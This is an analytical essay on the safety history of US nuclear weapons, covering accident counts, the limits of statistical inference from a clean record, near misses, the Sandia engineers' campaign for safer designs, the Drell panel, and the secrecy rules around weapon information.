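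### How many accidents?

The Defense Department compiled its list of 32 in the winter of 1980–81, a few months after a Titan II missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas. It counts an event as an accident if it leads to any of the following:

- an unauthorised launch or firing that could risk war
- a nuclear detonation
- the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon or radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
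- the theft, seizure or loss of a weapon or radioactive component, including dropping it from an aircraft in an emergency
- a "public hazard, actual or implied"

This is broader than Donnell's description of the 32 as cases of burning, detonation or escaping radioactive material. For example, the list includes a B-47 that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 carrying two nuclear cores and no bomb. But the list omits events that did little damage, whatever their cause. In 1963 a small rocket on a Titan missile fired by accident in a silo in Washington state, and the compilers left out the misfire because it did not harm the missile or warhead. The list does include a similar misfire in 1964, which knocked the warhead of a Minuteman missile in South Dakota 75 feet to the bottom of its silo. An engineer trying to prevent misfires would want to know about both.

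In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser said that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the bomb was incomplete or had no nuclear core. He also described a fire that the list omits. In January 1961, an F-100D fighter at Lakenheath, England, dropped its fuel tanks while starting its engines, and the burning fuel engulfed a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb. Firefighters put out the fire before the high explosive detonated. The fire should probably count as an accident under the department's definition, at least as a public hazard. The compilers believed their list was complete but admitted that reporting rules had varied among the armed services, especially in the early years.

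*Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (Defense Atomic Support Agency, 1967), which Schlosser also obtained, is a much longer list. It covers July 1957 to March 1967 and has about 1,000 entries by his count. Many are trivial. In one, a forklift pushed boxes of explosive castings off a trailer, and in another, a bomb fell into the sea and took in a pint of water. Other entries add detail to accidents on the official list. The Defense Department's summary of a 1959 fire on a parked F-100 reports that fire crews put it out in about seven minutes. The agency's entry on what appears to be the same fire adds that the front of the bomb's case melted off and that some detonators showed fire damage, although the explosive seemed unharmed.

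In Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), Schlosser describes a 1970 Sandia report that found at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. The Independent instead mentions at least 700 significant incidents. The two figures may describe the same record, since one event can involve several weapons. Neither article explains what Sandia meant by "significant".

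| Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (Department of Defense) | 1950–1980 | Events that meet the official definition of an accident |
| About 1,000 (Defense Atomic Support Agency) | July 1957–March 1967 | Accidents and incidents of all sizes, including some with training weapons |
| At least 700 (The Independent) | 1950–1968 | "Significant" incidents |
| At least 1,200 (Sandia, as Schlosser reports it) | 1950–March 1968 | Weapons in "significant" incidents and accidents |

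The engineer Nancy Leveson (2013), in *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, doubted the larger numbers. She wrote that everyone she knew in nuclear safety had heard of Goldsboro, and that she found it hard to believe 700 incidents had stayed unknown. But Schlosser says that Stevens and Robert Peurifoy, two of Sandia's leading safety engineers, had not seen the agency's list until he showed it to them, and had not heard of many of the events on it. Leveson's doubt is more persuasive as a warning about definitions, because the difference between 1,200 and 32 is not a count of disasters the Pentagon hid.

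### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that every accident has the same chance, *p*, of causing a nuclear explosion. The chance of getting through 32 accidents without one is

(1 − *p*)³²

If *p* is 9 percent, this comes to about 5 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record rules out only chances above about 9 percent, or one in eleven, per accident. If Schlosser is right that half the accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, only 16 count, and the limit rises to about 17 percent, or one in six.

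Demonstrating the Walske limit of one in a million would take three million clean accidents, or three million years at the official rate of about one accident a year.

The record of 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion is some evidence against a high risk. If each accident had a one in ten chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the United States would have had only about a 3 percent chance of avoiding one in all 32. But if the chance was one in fifty, the odds of avoiding one would have been slightly better than even. Someone who began by thinking one in fifty and one in a million equally likely should, given this record, consider one in a million about twice as likely as one in fifty. That is far too little evidence to establish that the weapons met the standard.

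Counting weapons instead of accidents gives a larger denominator but no stronger evidence against a disaster somewhere in the stockpile. Schlosser told Nextgov that the United States had built almost 70,000 nuclear weapons and that none had detonated by accident. By the same calculation, the average chance of an accidental explosion over a weapon's life was probably below one in 23,000. At that limit, 70,000 weapons would still be expected to produce about three accidental explosions.

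The accidents also tested the weapons' safety to very different degrees. A bomb that falls off a trailer is under much less stress than one in a bomber that is breaking apart. If each of the 32 accidents had a 2 percent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be about one in two. It would be about the same if the accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, had a 50 percent chance and the others had none. The absence of a nuclear explosion therefore doesn't show whether the risk was spread across every accident or concentrated in one.

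The accidents mostly involved older weapons. The official list has no entries after 1980, when bombs with strong and weak links were still a small part of the stockpile, so it provides almost no direct evidence about how those bombs behave in a crash. The lack of later accidents is good news, but much of it may be due to the end of airborne alert flights, so it doesn't show that the newer weapons would survive a crash.

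Officials have nonetheless found the lack of an accidental nuclear detonation reassuring. In the mid-1970s, when Sandia's experts could not show how unsafe the existing weapons were, senior officials decided that it was acceptable to "do more studies" and replace the weapons gradually. According to the National Security Archive's account of Brodie's review, they decided this because no accidental detonation had occurred. By then the United States had had most of the 32 accidents. That record could not justify much confidence that the next accident would also end without a nuclear detonation, particularly if it involved a design that had never been in a severe crash.

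### What near misses add

Near misses show which barriers failed and whether they failed together, which a count of explosions does not. Suppose a designer had expected the pins and the ready-safe switch each to fail independently in one accident in a thousand, and so both to fail together in one in a million. At Goldsboro the break-up of the aircraft pulled the pins from both bombs. Jones thought that a B-52 breaking up in the air was likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion". If he was right, the pins would add almost no protection in such a crash, and the estimate for that kind of accident would rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. A record of 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion would barely change the estimate.

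That reasoning requires knowing which barriers were in place. One entry on the Defense Atomic Support Agency's list describes a crew unloading an inert Mark 6 training bomb while its arming wires were still attached to the aircraft. As the crew lowered the bomb, the wires pulled out, the normal firing sequence began and the detonator circuits fired. The agency had several very similar reports. The same mistake with a live bomb might have been catastrophic, but the training bomb had red arming plugs installed, which should not be in a live bomb on the ground. The incident is therefore good evidence that crews forget to disconnect wires, but weaker evidence about the chance of a nuclear explosion, unless crews also made mistakes with the plugs.

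The danger can also continue after an accident. According to a report summarised by the National Security Archive, Sandia engineers worried after the 1964 Minuteman accident that static electricity from the recovery crane might reach the damaged warhead. A laboratory official had advised the Air Force not to move the warhead until specialists arrived. The specialists insulated it from the crane and lifted it out in a nylon cargo net. The accident counts as a safe outcome on the official list partly because the official's advice arrived in time.

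The number of reported near misses may rise because crews have become more willing to report mistakes, even if the danger has not increased. The better measure of danger is how often the same barrier fails, compared with how often a crash or a crew tests it.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Social scientists disagree about what near misses reveal. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and developed a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for people to intervene. In such a system, Perrow argued, small faults will eventually combine into a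 disaster, however careful the staff. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is one more part that can interact with the others. He thought nuclear weapons were risky enough that people should abandon them.

Goldsboro fits the theory well. Designers added the cord so that a crew could remove the safing pins on purpose. A fuel leak in the wing led to a structural failure, which pulled the cord, and the bombs began arming within seconds. An engineer studying wing tanks would probably not have considered how they might affect a safing pin.

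Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which did dangerous work every day with few serious accidents. They found that leaders gave safety high priority, people and equipment backed one another up, junior staff could act on problems they saw, and everyone trained constantly and learned from mistakes. Their work became known as high-reliability theory.

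The nuclear weapons programme also provides evidence for this view. Souder spent seven months on the armed switches even though the Pentagon did not classify the discovery as an accident. In 1962, when Sandia became concerned that radio and radar signals might set off small electrical charges inside weapons, it searched the whole stockpile. According to Stevens, Sandia found such a charge serving as the main safing device in the B27 bomb. The military took the B27s out of operation and Sandia redesigned the circuit, without waiting for a bomb to explode.

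But a carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times and quickly finds out when a procedure is bad. The people who look after nuclear weapons hope never to see the event they are trying to prevent, so they have to learn from drills, small faults and near misses. They also need to hear about those faults, and Stevens and Peurifoy had not heard about many of them.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using records of American nuclear operations, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He chose nuclear weapons as a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the United States had avoided accidental nuclear war and accidental nuclear detonations, and the military had spent heavily on preventing them. Finding serious safety problems even there would support the theory.

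Sagan found many close calls during the Cuban missile crisis. One night, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. The alarm spread to nearby bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin a wiring error set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

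Sagan cites the 1968 crash near Thule as a case in which a safety measure created a new danger. The Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 in the air near the base's missile-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed close to the radar and one of the bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost both the radar and the aircraft at once, and other sensors might have detected a nuclear explosion. Headquarters could then have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack, the kind of false alarm the flight was meant to prevent.

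Sagan concluded that the history supported Perrow more than the high-reliability researchers. He also stressed that organisations often learned less than they should, because commanders had reasons to protect their reputations and to describe a contained failure as a success. La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had misrepresented the work of his group at Berkeley. He said the group had described how certain organisations performed well, and had never claimed that good management could make accidents impossible.

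La Porte's reply is partly right, since both sides can explain almost any record. Perrow's theory predicts a disaster eventually but gives no rate, so no number of years without one can refute it. A high-reliability researcher can take a contained failure as evidence that the backups work. Sagan's evidence is most useful on the narrower questions of whether the backups were independent and whether the organisation learned from its failures. At Thule, Volk Field and Goldsboro, the backups were less independent than their designers had assumed. The record on learning is mixed, since the Air Force pulled the Mark 39s from service until it had modified them but kept flying armed B-52s on airborne alert for seven more years.

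### Good design or good luck?

The best evidence that weapon design prevented nuclear explosions comes from accidents in which the high explosive detonated. In November 1958 a B-47 carrying a sealed-pit Mark 39 caught fire on take-off from Dyess Air Force Base in Texas and crashed. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's list records a one-point detonation of the bomb's primary, which left a crater 35 feet across but caused no nuclear explosion. High explosive also detonated in bombs at Palomares, again without a nuclear yield. These results depended on the shape and materials of the primary and had little to do with electrical switches. The detonations were direct, if unintended, tests of one-point safety, although each tested only the point where it began.

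The ready-safe switch was also a sensible precaution because it depended on a signal from the crew, and it worked in the bomb that came closest to exploding. Schlosser himself told Nextgov that the clean record was "not sheer dumb luck", and credited elaborate safety systems and personal heroism.

But the designers did not control everything that affected the outcome. A loose nut like the one Souder found might have armed the switches on the B-52 before it took off, or a damaged cable might have carried current around them. Schlosser also told Drollette about a Navy crew that in 1960 unloaded a rocket-propelled version of the Mark 7 bomb while its firing unit was fully charged. At a NATO base that year, the physicist Harold Agnew watched handlers start a Mark 7's arming sequence by pulling out its arming wires as they removed it from an aircraft. Those stories rest partly on memory, but they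 describe the same mistake that the Defense Atomic Support Agency recorded with training bombs.

Design therefore explains the lack of a nuclear yield better at Dyess than at Goldsboro. Designers had built primaries to avoid a nuclear yield if the explosive detonated at one point, but nobody had intended the safety of a bomb in a disintegrating aircraft to depend on one low-voltage switch, of a type that sometimes armed itself.

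Schlosser draws a stronger conclusion from the near misses, telling Drollette that as long as the odds of an accidental detonation are above zero, one will eventually happen. That is true if the odds stay constant and people keep nuclear weapons forever. If the risk falls quickly enough, an accidental detonation may never happen. A risk of 1 percent a year that halves every decade adds up to only about an 18 percent chance of an accidental detonation, however long the weapons exist. Removing bombs from aircraft, retiring older designs and reducing the stockpile all lower the yearly risk. The accident record gives good reasons to do those things, but it cannot show how far the risk has fallen.

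## How experts came to revise their view that the weapons were safe enough

Officials in the 1970s were reassured that there had been no accidental nuclear explosion. But Sandia engineers had been burning and crushing weapon parts to see how they failed, and in 1974 they warned that many weapons carried by aircraft were too dangerous to keep on alert. The weapon that worried them most stayed on bombers for another 16 years.

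### The Fowler letter

In late 1973 Robert Peurifoy, the new head of weapon development at Sandia, reviewed the stockpile in light of those experiments. He concluded that the air-delivered weapons were a serious risk, and proposed fitting the older bombs with strong and weak links. According to Stevens, Vice President Glenn Fowler, who was Peurifoy's superior, agreed, but other senior managers did not. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Albert Narath, successfully opposed recommending the change, arguing that it would imply that Sandia had been imperfect. They also thought that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the work would take money from more challenging research.

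Fowler and Peurifoy then took their concerns to Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw military applications for the civilian side of the programme. He and his staff showed little interest, so the two men put their concerns on the formal record. In a letter of 15 November 1974, Fowler recommended that over the next ten years the government retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others with new designs. In the meantime, he wrote, the secretary of defense should be told about the risk, and the military should keep these weapons on quick-reaction alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

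Graves visited Sandia with Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons. Stan Spray, a Sandia engineer, showed them weapon parts that had been burned or crushed in tests and real accidents. Sandia staff called this the "Burned-Board Briefing", after a charred circuit board in the display. Stevens heard that the two men were so angry that their comments "defied reason". The National Security Archive says they took the briefing as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile. The visit still did some good, because Cotter's aide, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon made insensitive high explosive compulsory for the only new weapon then in development. Brodie also wrote the secret safety review of 1987.

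Sandia kept giving the briefing, and Stevens counted about 245 presentations by mid-1985. The audiences included generals and the civilian heads of armed services, and by 1990 some 5,000 people had seen it. Secrecy kept the problem from the public, but it cannot explain why people with clearances took so long to act.

### Why the changes took so long

Officials responded to the Fowler letter by asking for detailed safety studies of each weapon. Stevens considered this mostly a delaying tactic, but the request was reasonable, because Sandia wanted the government to rebuild or scrap a large part of the stockpile and could not say how much each change would reduce the risk. But if nobody could calculate how a damaged bomb would behave, more studies were unlikely to settle the question, and the bombs stayed on alert in the meantime.

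The full version of the Drell review, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), explains that the programme for modernising old weapons also had a limited budget and gave priority to building new ones. Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", and the military set the operational requirements. Taking weapons off alert would have reduced the force that could respond quickly to a Soviet attack.

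The Department of Energy and the Pentagon shared responsibility for safety, but not equally. The military service that would use a weapon always chaired the joint groups that reviewed its safety, and usually supplied most of the members. In 1987 Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council to settle disputes between the departments. Two of its three members came from the Pentagon, and for more than three years the Department of Energy had only temporary officials in the job that carried the third seat.

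In 1985, a presidential task group under Judge William Clark noted that engineers had identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer. The group found it "distressing that it took until 1984 to begin modifying weapons".

### The W69 and the SRAM missile

The hardest case was the W69, the warhead of the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM), which bombers had carried since 1972. It had no strong and weak links and no insensitive high explosive. Drell and colleagues write that experts worried a bomber might catch fire while its crew practised starting the engines, or that another aircraft might crash into a loaded bomber parked near the runway. Either accident could scatter plutonium, and the panel did not rule out a nuclear explosion.

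A timeline in Stevens's history shows several plans to replace or upgrade the missile, most of which the government abandoned. Each plan gave officials a reason not to spend money on the existing warhead.

In February 1988 Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of weapons programmes at the Department of Energy, and asked him to bring the Nuclear Weapons Council to Sandia for a briefing. Peurifoy received no reply. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with Joseph Salgado, the under secretary of energy. Salgado agreed that it was serious and that both cabinet secretaries should have heard about it, but he sent Welber back to Wade. Wade then exchanged letters with Robert Barker, who now held Cotter's old job at the Pentagon. Stevens calls the letters "evasive".

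That summer a review panel led by Gordon Moe, an executive at a defence contractor, told the Department of Energy that "attention to safety has waned". It warned that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until officials dealt with the known problems. The panel was not fully independent of Sandia, since Peurifoy was its technical adviser and Stevens drafted a list of topics for it to discuss.

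Sandia's managers were cautious about pressing the government on the remaining dangers. Just before he left in 1989, Welber received a draft letter to the under secretary about them. He softened the wording and addressed it to Wade instead, to preserve good relations with the office Sandia reported to. Nobody answered it. In March of that year, Peurifoy had Sandia's lawyers examine whether the laboratory had warned the government adequately, and they concluded that it had. When Sandia staff tried to include the W69 in the annual safety report to the president, officers working for Barker and Wade resisted.

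The warning reached the cabinet by chance. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn of Ohio was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and he stopped at Sandia for a half-day of briefings. After listening to Peurifoy, he asked whether the new secretary of energy, Admiral James Watkins, knew about the problem. Glenn was about to see Watkins on another visit and said he would raise it. The Department of Energy then hired Moe to brief Watkins and the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney. Moe wanted Peurifoy there, but Peurifoy's boss, Narath, who had opposed the refit in 1974 and was now Sandia's president, wanted him at a staff meeting instead. Narath at first refused to approve the trip but eventually allowed it.

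The missiles stayed on the bombers for another year. A new safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council ordered a study of the W69. Barker required the study to estimate probabilities, although the Department of Energy had long maintained that how a damaged weapon would behave was too unpredictable for that. The study supported the department's view that the W69 was not safe enough.

On 23 May 1990 the directors of all three weapons laboratories told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the missile should come off alert bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* reported that John Tuck, the under secretary of energy, assured the same hearing that all the weapons were safe, but conceded that the missile would "probably" come off alert. John Nuckolls of Livermore told reporters that the odds of an accident involving the missiles were much less than one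 in 100. Those odds are not very reassuring for a weapon that could contaminate a city, and they are hard to interpret without knowing whether he meant the risk per year or over the missile's whole life.

The Washington Post had first reported the story that morning. Two days later, according to Stevens, the Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missiles on alert. On 8 June Cheney ordered them off the alert bombers, and in December he made the order permanent.

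Stevens calls it "nonsensical" to think that the laboratory directors caused the government to act in 1990. He credits persistence, luck and a leak to the press. The timing partly supports him, because Cheney had known about the danger for months and acted only after newspapers reported it. But the directors' testimony made it much harder for the Pentagon to dismiss the reports. The concerns about the W69 that Cheney acted on dated from 1974, so no newly discovered fault in the weapon explains why the government acted when it did.

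### What three-dimensional calculations revealed

New evidence mattered much more for nuclear artillery shells. Designers had long used two-dimensional computer models to check one-point safety, the rule that an explosion starting at a single point must produce almost no nuclear yield. These models typically treat the weapon as symmetrical around an axis, so they represent an impact away from that axis as a ring around the weapon instead of the single spot that a real bullet or fragment would hit.

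By the late 1980s, supercomputers had become at least a hundred times more powerful, and designers could simulate an explosion in three dimensions. Drell and colleagues reported that the older models had been "inadequate, and in some cases misleading". For some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was higher than experts had believed. They named those warheads only in a classified section of their report.

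In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* (September 1990), Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who advised members of Congress, named three artillery shells, the W48, W79 and W82, that did not entirely meet the requirements for nuclear safety. Von Hippel inferred that these were the warheads with the one-point problem, and explained why shells are hard to make safe. A shell has to fit inside a gun barrel, which leaves little room for explosive around the plutonium. The core must therefore be closer to a runaway chain reaction before it is compressed, and a lopsided explosion may be enough to start one. The published evidence does not show whether any other type had the same fault.

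The calculations were not accurate enough to certify a weapon. Kidder (1991) explained in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* that designers used them to find the point where a detonation would be most dangerous, then carried out a nuclear test with the explosion starting there.

According to the Los Angeles Times, investigators found the problem with the W79 shells in early 1988. In September 1990 Kidder wrote that the shells were "now one-point safe" and that a permanent repair would need no more nuclear tests. The Drell panel praised the speed of this work and contrasted it with problems that officials had left alone for far too long. The laboratories could show where the shells had broken a definite rule, whereas with the W69, engineers were asking officials to act on a danger they could not quantify. The public did not learn about the problem with the shells for about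 two years.

### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee had decided to investigate before the newspaper stories appeared. Kidder reprints a letter of 3 May 1990 in which the committee's leaders told Watkins that the laboratory directors had raised safety issues at a recent hearing, and that three physicists would evaluate them. So the directors' testimony led to the outside review, whatever part it played in the decision on the W69.

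Sidney Drell of Stanford University chaired the committee. The other members were Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, one of the laboratories under review. All three had done secret government work. The committee asked for full access to the laboratories and their current studies, and Watkins promised his department's cooperation. The panel could therefore see designs and calculations that ordinary critics could not.

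The panel reported in December. At the start of 1990, just over half the stockpile had the modern system of strong and weak links. Most weapons would have to be modified or retired to meet current safety criteria, 22 years after the Pentagon set its numerical limits. For some weapons, the experts lacked the data for a credible safety analysis.

The panel wrote in the House Armed Services Committee report that the burden of proof in a dispute should shift to showing that a weapon was safe, "rather than being satisfied with lack of evidence that it is unsafe". It recommended that "red teams" of experts who had not worked on a weapon look for dangers its designers had missed. A team could take any disagreement it could not resolve to the secretaries of defense and energy. The panel also wanted a permanent advisory committee, and wanted the Department of Energy's representative to chair the Nuclear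 Weapons Council whenever the council discussed safety.

The panel recommended strong and weak links for the whole stockpile, and insensitive high explosive and fire-resistant pits for every weapon carried by aircraft. It thought taking the SRAM off alert was not enough if the Air Force would load the missiles again in a crisis, when crews would be under the most stress.

### Was the Trident warhead safe?

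The panel examined the W88, the new warhead of the Navy's Trident II submarine missile, especially closely. Officials had chosen conventional explosive for it in 1983 to save weight. That choice was riskier because up to eight warheads sat in a ring around the missile's third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant could detonate. If a crane dropped a missile while loading it into a submarine, the motor might explode and its fragments might hit a warhead in several places at once. One-point safety does not cover a detonation that starts in several places. Specialists had dismissed such a detonation as too unlikely, but an exploding motor next to the warheads makes it easier to imagine.

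Drell and colleagues compared how easily the two explosives detonate:

| | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Impact speed needed to detonate it | About 100 mph | 1,200–1,300 mph |
| Shock pressure needed to detonate it | 20 kilobars | 90 kilobars |

Switching to a third-stage propellant that was very hard to detonate would reduce the missile's range by less than 4 percent. The panel also pointed out that arms treaties might soon reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With a lighter load, the missile could use safer explosive and propellant and still fly farther than before.

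Cheney had defended the W88 on 23 May, the day of the Senate hearing. He called it "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed" and said it met "all the current nuclear explosive safety standards", the Los Angeles Times reported. He had some expert support. Kidder thought that insensitive explosive would make the missile safer, but that the safety tests so far suggested the missile could meet the requirements without it. But the requirements set no numerical limit on plutonium scatter, so a warhead could meet them and still pose the danger that worried the critics.

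The Drell panel asked for more data to establish "how well, or whether" the missile and warhead met modern standards, but it did not call the W88 unsafe. Seven months earlier, Cheney had spoken with more confidence than the evidence available to the panel could justify.

On the panel's recommendation, the Navy removed one danger at little cost by loading the missile into the submarine before attaching the warheads, so that a dropped missile could not set them off. Kidder noted that this did not make up for the lack of insensitive explosive. He also thought the panel had largely overlooked the older W76 warhead, which had the same arrangement on the earlier Trident missile and was in service in far greater numbers.

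### Kidder's disagreement over remedies

In 1990 the laboratories' main argument against a ban on nuclear testing was that they needed tests to make weapons safer. Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, made the same argument in a letter to Senator Edward Kennedy that July. Kennedy and four other members of Congress then asked Kidder to review the Drell panel's work and estimate how many tests were needed for safety.

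Kidder graded each weapon by its safety features. A weapon with strong and weak links, insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit got an A, and a weapon with none of these got a D. Only three types in the stockpile got an A. The W69 got a D and the W88 a C. The grades were not estimates of how likely a weapon was to explode.

He agreed with the panel about most of the faults but preferred different remedies.

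| Issue | Drell and colleagues | Kidder |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons carried by aircraft | Add insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits | Stop flying them in peacetime, and keep loaded aircraft away from busy runways, refuelling and engine starts |
| Trident missiles | Review the W88 | Review the W88 and the W76 |
| Designs that keep plutonium apart from the explosive until arming | Study them aggressively | Laboratories have tried for 15 years without a practical result |
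| Nuclear tests needed | No estimate | 10 to 20 |

Kidder's estimate of the number of tests needed depended heavily on how quickly the government retired old weapons. Under the existing schedule, 13 types without insensitive explosive would still be in service in 1995. At an average of six tests for each redesign, replacing them would take about 80 tests. If the government retired old weapons faster, only three such types would remain, and replacing them would take about 20 tests. Using warheads that the laboratories had already tested could reduce the total to ten.

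The disagreement was partly about goals. Von Hippel observed that Kidder considered a test ban an important aim, while the panel did not directly address it. A physicist who wants a test ban has a reason to look for remedies that need few tests, and a weapons laboratory has a reason to find more work for its designers. Readers can at least check Kidder's arithmetic, because he published the number of weapon types and the tests he assumed for each.

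### What the government fixed and what it accepted

The end of the Cold War solved many of the problems without new designs. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells, take its bombers off alert and remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships. He also cancelled the SRAM II, the planned replacement for the missile carrying the W69. In a December update to *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (1991), Kidder calculated that once the older weapons were gone, every remaining type would have both modern electrical safety and insensitive explosive, except the W76 and W88 on submarine missiles and the W78 on the land-based Minuteman III. Giving all three insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits would take 11 to 13 nuclear tests.

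The government decided to leave the warheads and propellants as they were. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello 1995), a paper for a group that opposed new weapons work, collected the official explanations. Barker told the Senate in 1992 that there was "not now sufficient evidence to warrant our changing either warheads or propellants". This put the burden of proof back on the people asking for a change, which the Drell panel had said should not happen. In 1993 John Deutch of the Pentagon said that insensitive explosive for the W88 would not be worth its cost of more than $3 billion. A Navy admiral went further, telling senators that it would bring "no gain in safety", which is hard to reconcile with the panel's comparison of the two explosives. Deutch's argument was stronger because he acknowledged a trade-off, and the Navy's new loading procedure had already reduced the benefit of a redesign.

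Drell himself came to oppose changing the nuclear parts of the remaining weapons. He and Peurifoy argued that ending nuclear tests would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which would do more for the world's safety than further improvements to part of the American arsenal. They thought that without tests, a redesigned warhead would be less trustworthy than one the laboratories had already proved. If the Trident missiles needed more protection, the Navy could put a blast shield around the motor or change the propellant.

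The reforms to the safety bureaucracy were less durable. In 1991 Cheney and Watkins signed a joint policy on weapon safety, as the panel had recommended. But according to Stevens, the departments sent increasingly junior people to the Nuclear Weapons Council's safety committee, and in 1994 the council merged it with another committee for "efficiency". One of the safety committee's original members protested in writing that the merger would cripple its work on safety.

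Mello expected the W78 to leave service under the START II arms treaty, but the treaty never came into force. In 2026 the W76, W78 and W88 are all still in the American stockpile and still use conventional high explosive.

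## What is kept secret, why, and who is kept from knowing it

The public learned about the W69 and the faulty artillery shells years after the engineers did. Nobody had to decide to hide those faults, because nearly everything about the design of an American nuclear weapon is secret from the start. There are good reasons for much of this secrecy, but it can also hide mistakes, and it has kept information from people inside the weapons programme as well as from the public.

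### Secret from the start

Information about nuclear weapons is secret by default in the United States, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official decides that releasing it would damage national security. Quist (2002), in *Security Classification of Information*, explains that when Congress moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian commission in 1946, it kept the "comprehensive, rigid controls" of wartime and named the protected information Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set the current definition. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

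The law applies even if nobody has stamped a document secret. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, with no government connection, has created Restricted Data, which remains secret until the Department of Energy declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Formerly Restricted Data is also secret, despite its name. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* defines it as information that the energy and defence departments jointly judge to be mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons. Examples include the number of warheads and where the military keeps them. Moving this information out of the stricter Restricted Data category lets the armed services handle it much like their other secrets. Under the U.S. Code, officials can also move some of it back if they find that this would serve national security.

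| Label | What it covers | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Weapon design and manufacture, and production of the nuclear material | Department of Energy |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Mainly the military use of weapons | Departments of Energy and Defense together |
| National security information | Other military, diplomatic and intelligence secrets | The agency that classified it, under a presidential order |
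| Official Use Only | Sensitive material that is not classified | The agency that holds it |

These decisions can depend on who is in office. In 2010 the government published the size of the stockpile, and after that officials decided each year whether to update the figure. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*, the last figure they released before refusing in 2019 was 3,822 warheads, as of September 2017, which they had published in 2018. The next administration published newer figures in 2021 and 2024. It is hard to see how the danger of publishing the figure could have changed enough in those years to explain the reversals.

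Even with a security clearance, a person may read this information only if they need it for a particular job. The Department of Energy enforces this rule by dividing weapon data into numbered "Sigma" categories. Sigma 15 covers how the locks against unauthorised use work, and Sigma 14 covers ways to bypass them. An engineer who studies how a bomb behaves in a fire may therefore not be allowed to read about its coded lock.

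Officials protect the locations of nuclear weapons with a simpler rule, which is to neither confirm nor deny that weapons are at any particular place, even when there are none. If they denied having weapons at the empty bases, their silence about the others would reveal where the weapons were. The policy has caused trouble with allies. In 1985 New Zealand, whose government had banned nuclear-armed ships, turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because U.S. officials would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its security commitments to New Zealand the following year.

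Officials can make an exception after an accident. In its list of 32 accidents, the Defense Department said it had decided whether to announce them "depending upon the possibility of public hazard or alarm". That wording is ambiguous, since fear of alarm could be a reason to reassure people or to tell them nothing. According to the blog Unredacted (2013), the public did not know about some of the accidents until the department issued the list.

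### How information gets out

Anyone can ask for a government record under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The agency must release it unless an exemption applies, such as those for classified information. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal and then sue, although judges seldom overrule an agency on national security.

Mandatory declassification review is a separate procedure based on a presidential order. The requester names a document, and the agency has to review it and release whatever no longer needs protection. An interagency panel can overrule a refusal, but it has no authority over Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. People who request information about weapon design therefore can't appeal to the panel, which is the most useful part of the process.

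These routes can be very slow. In March 2014, the National Security Archive requested Stevens's history of weapon safety at Sandia. It published a censored copy in November 2022 and was still appealing against the deletions.

Reviewers also have good reason to be cautious. Under a law reprinted in the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*, the secretary of energy must report every quarter on any Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data that agencies have released by mistake while declassifying records. Congress did not ask for a similar report on information withheld without good reason, so a reviewer is much less likely to get into trouble for deleting too much than for deleting too little.

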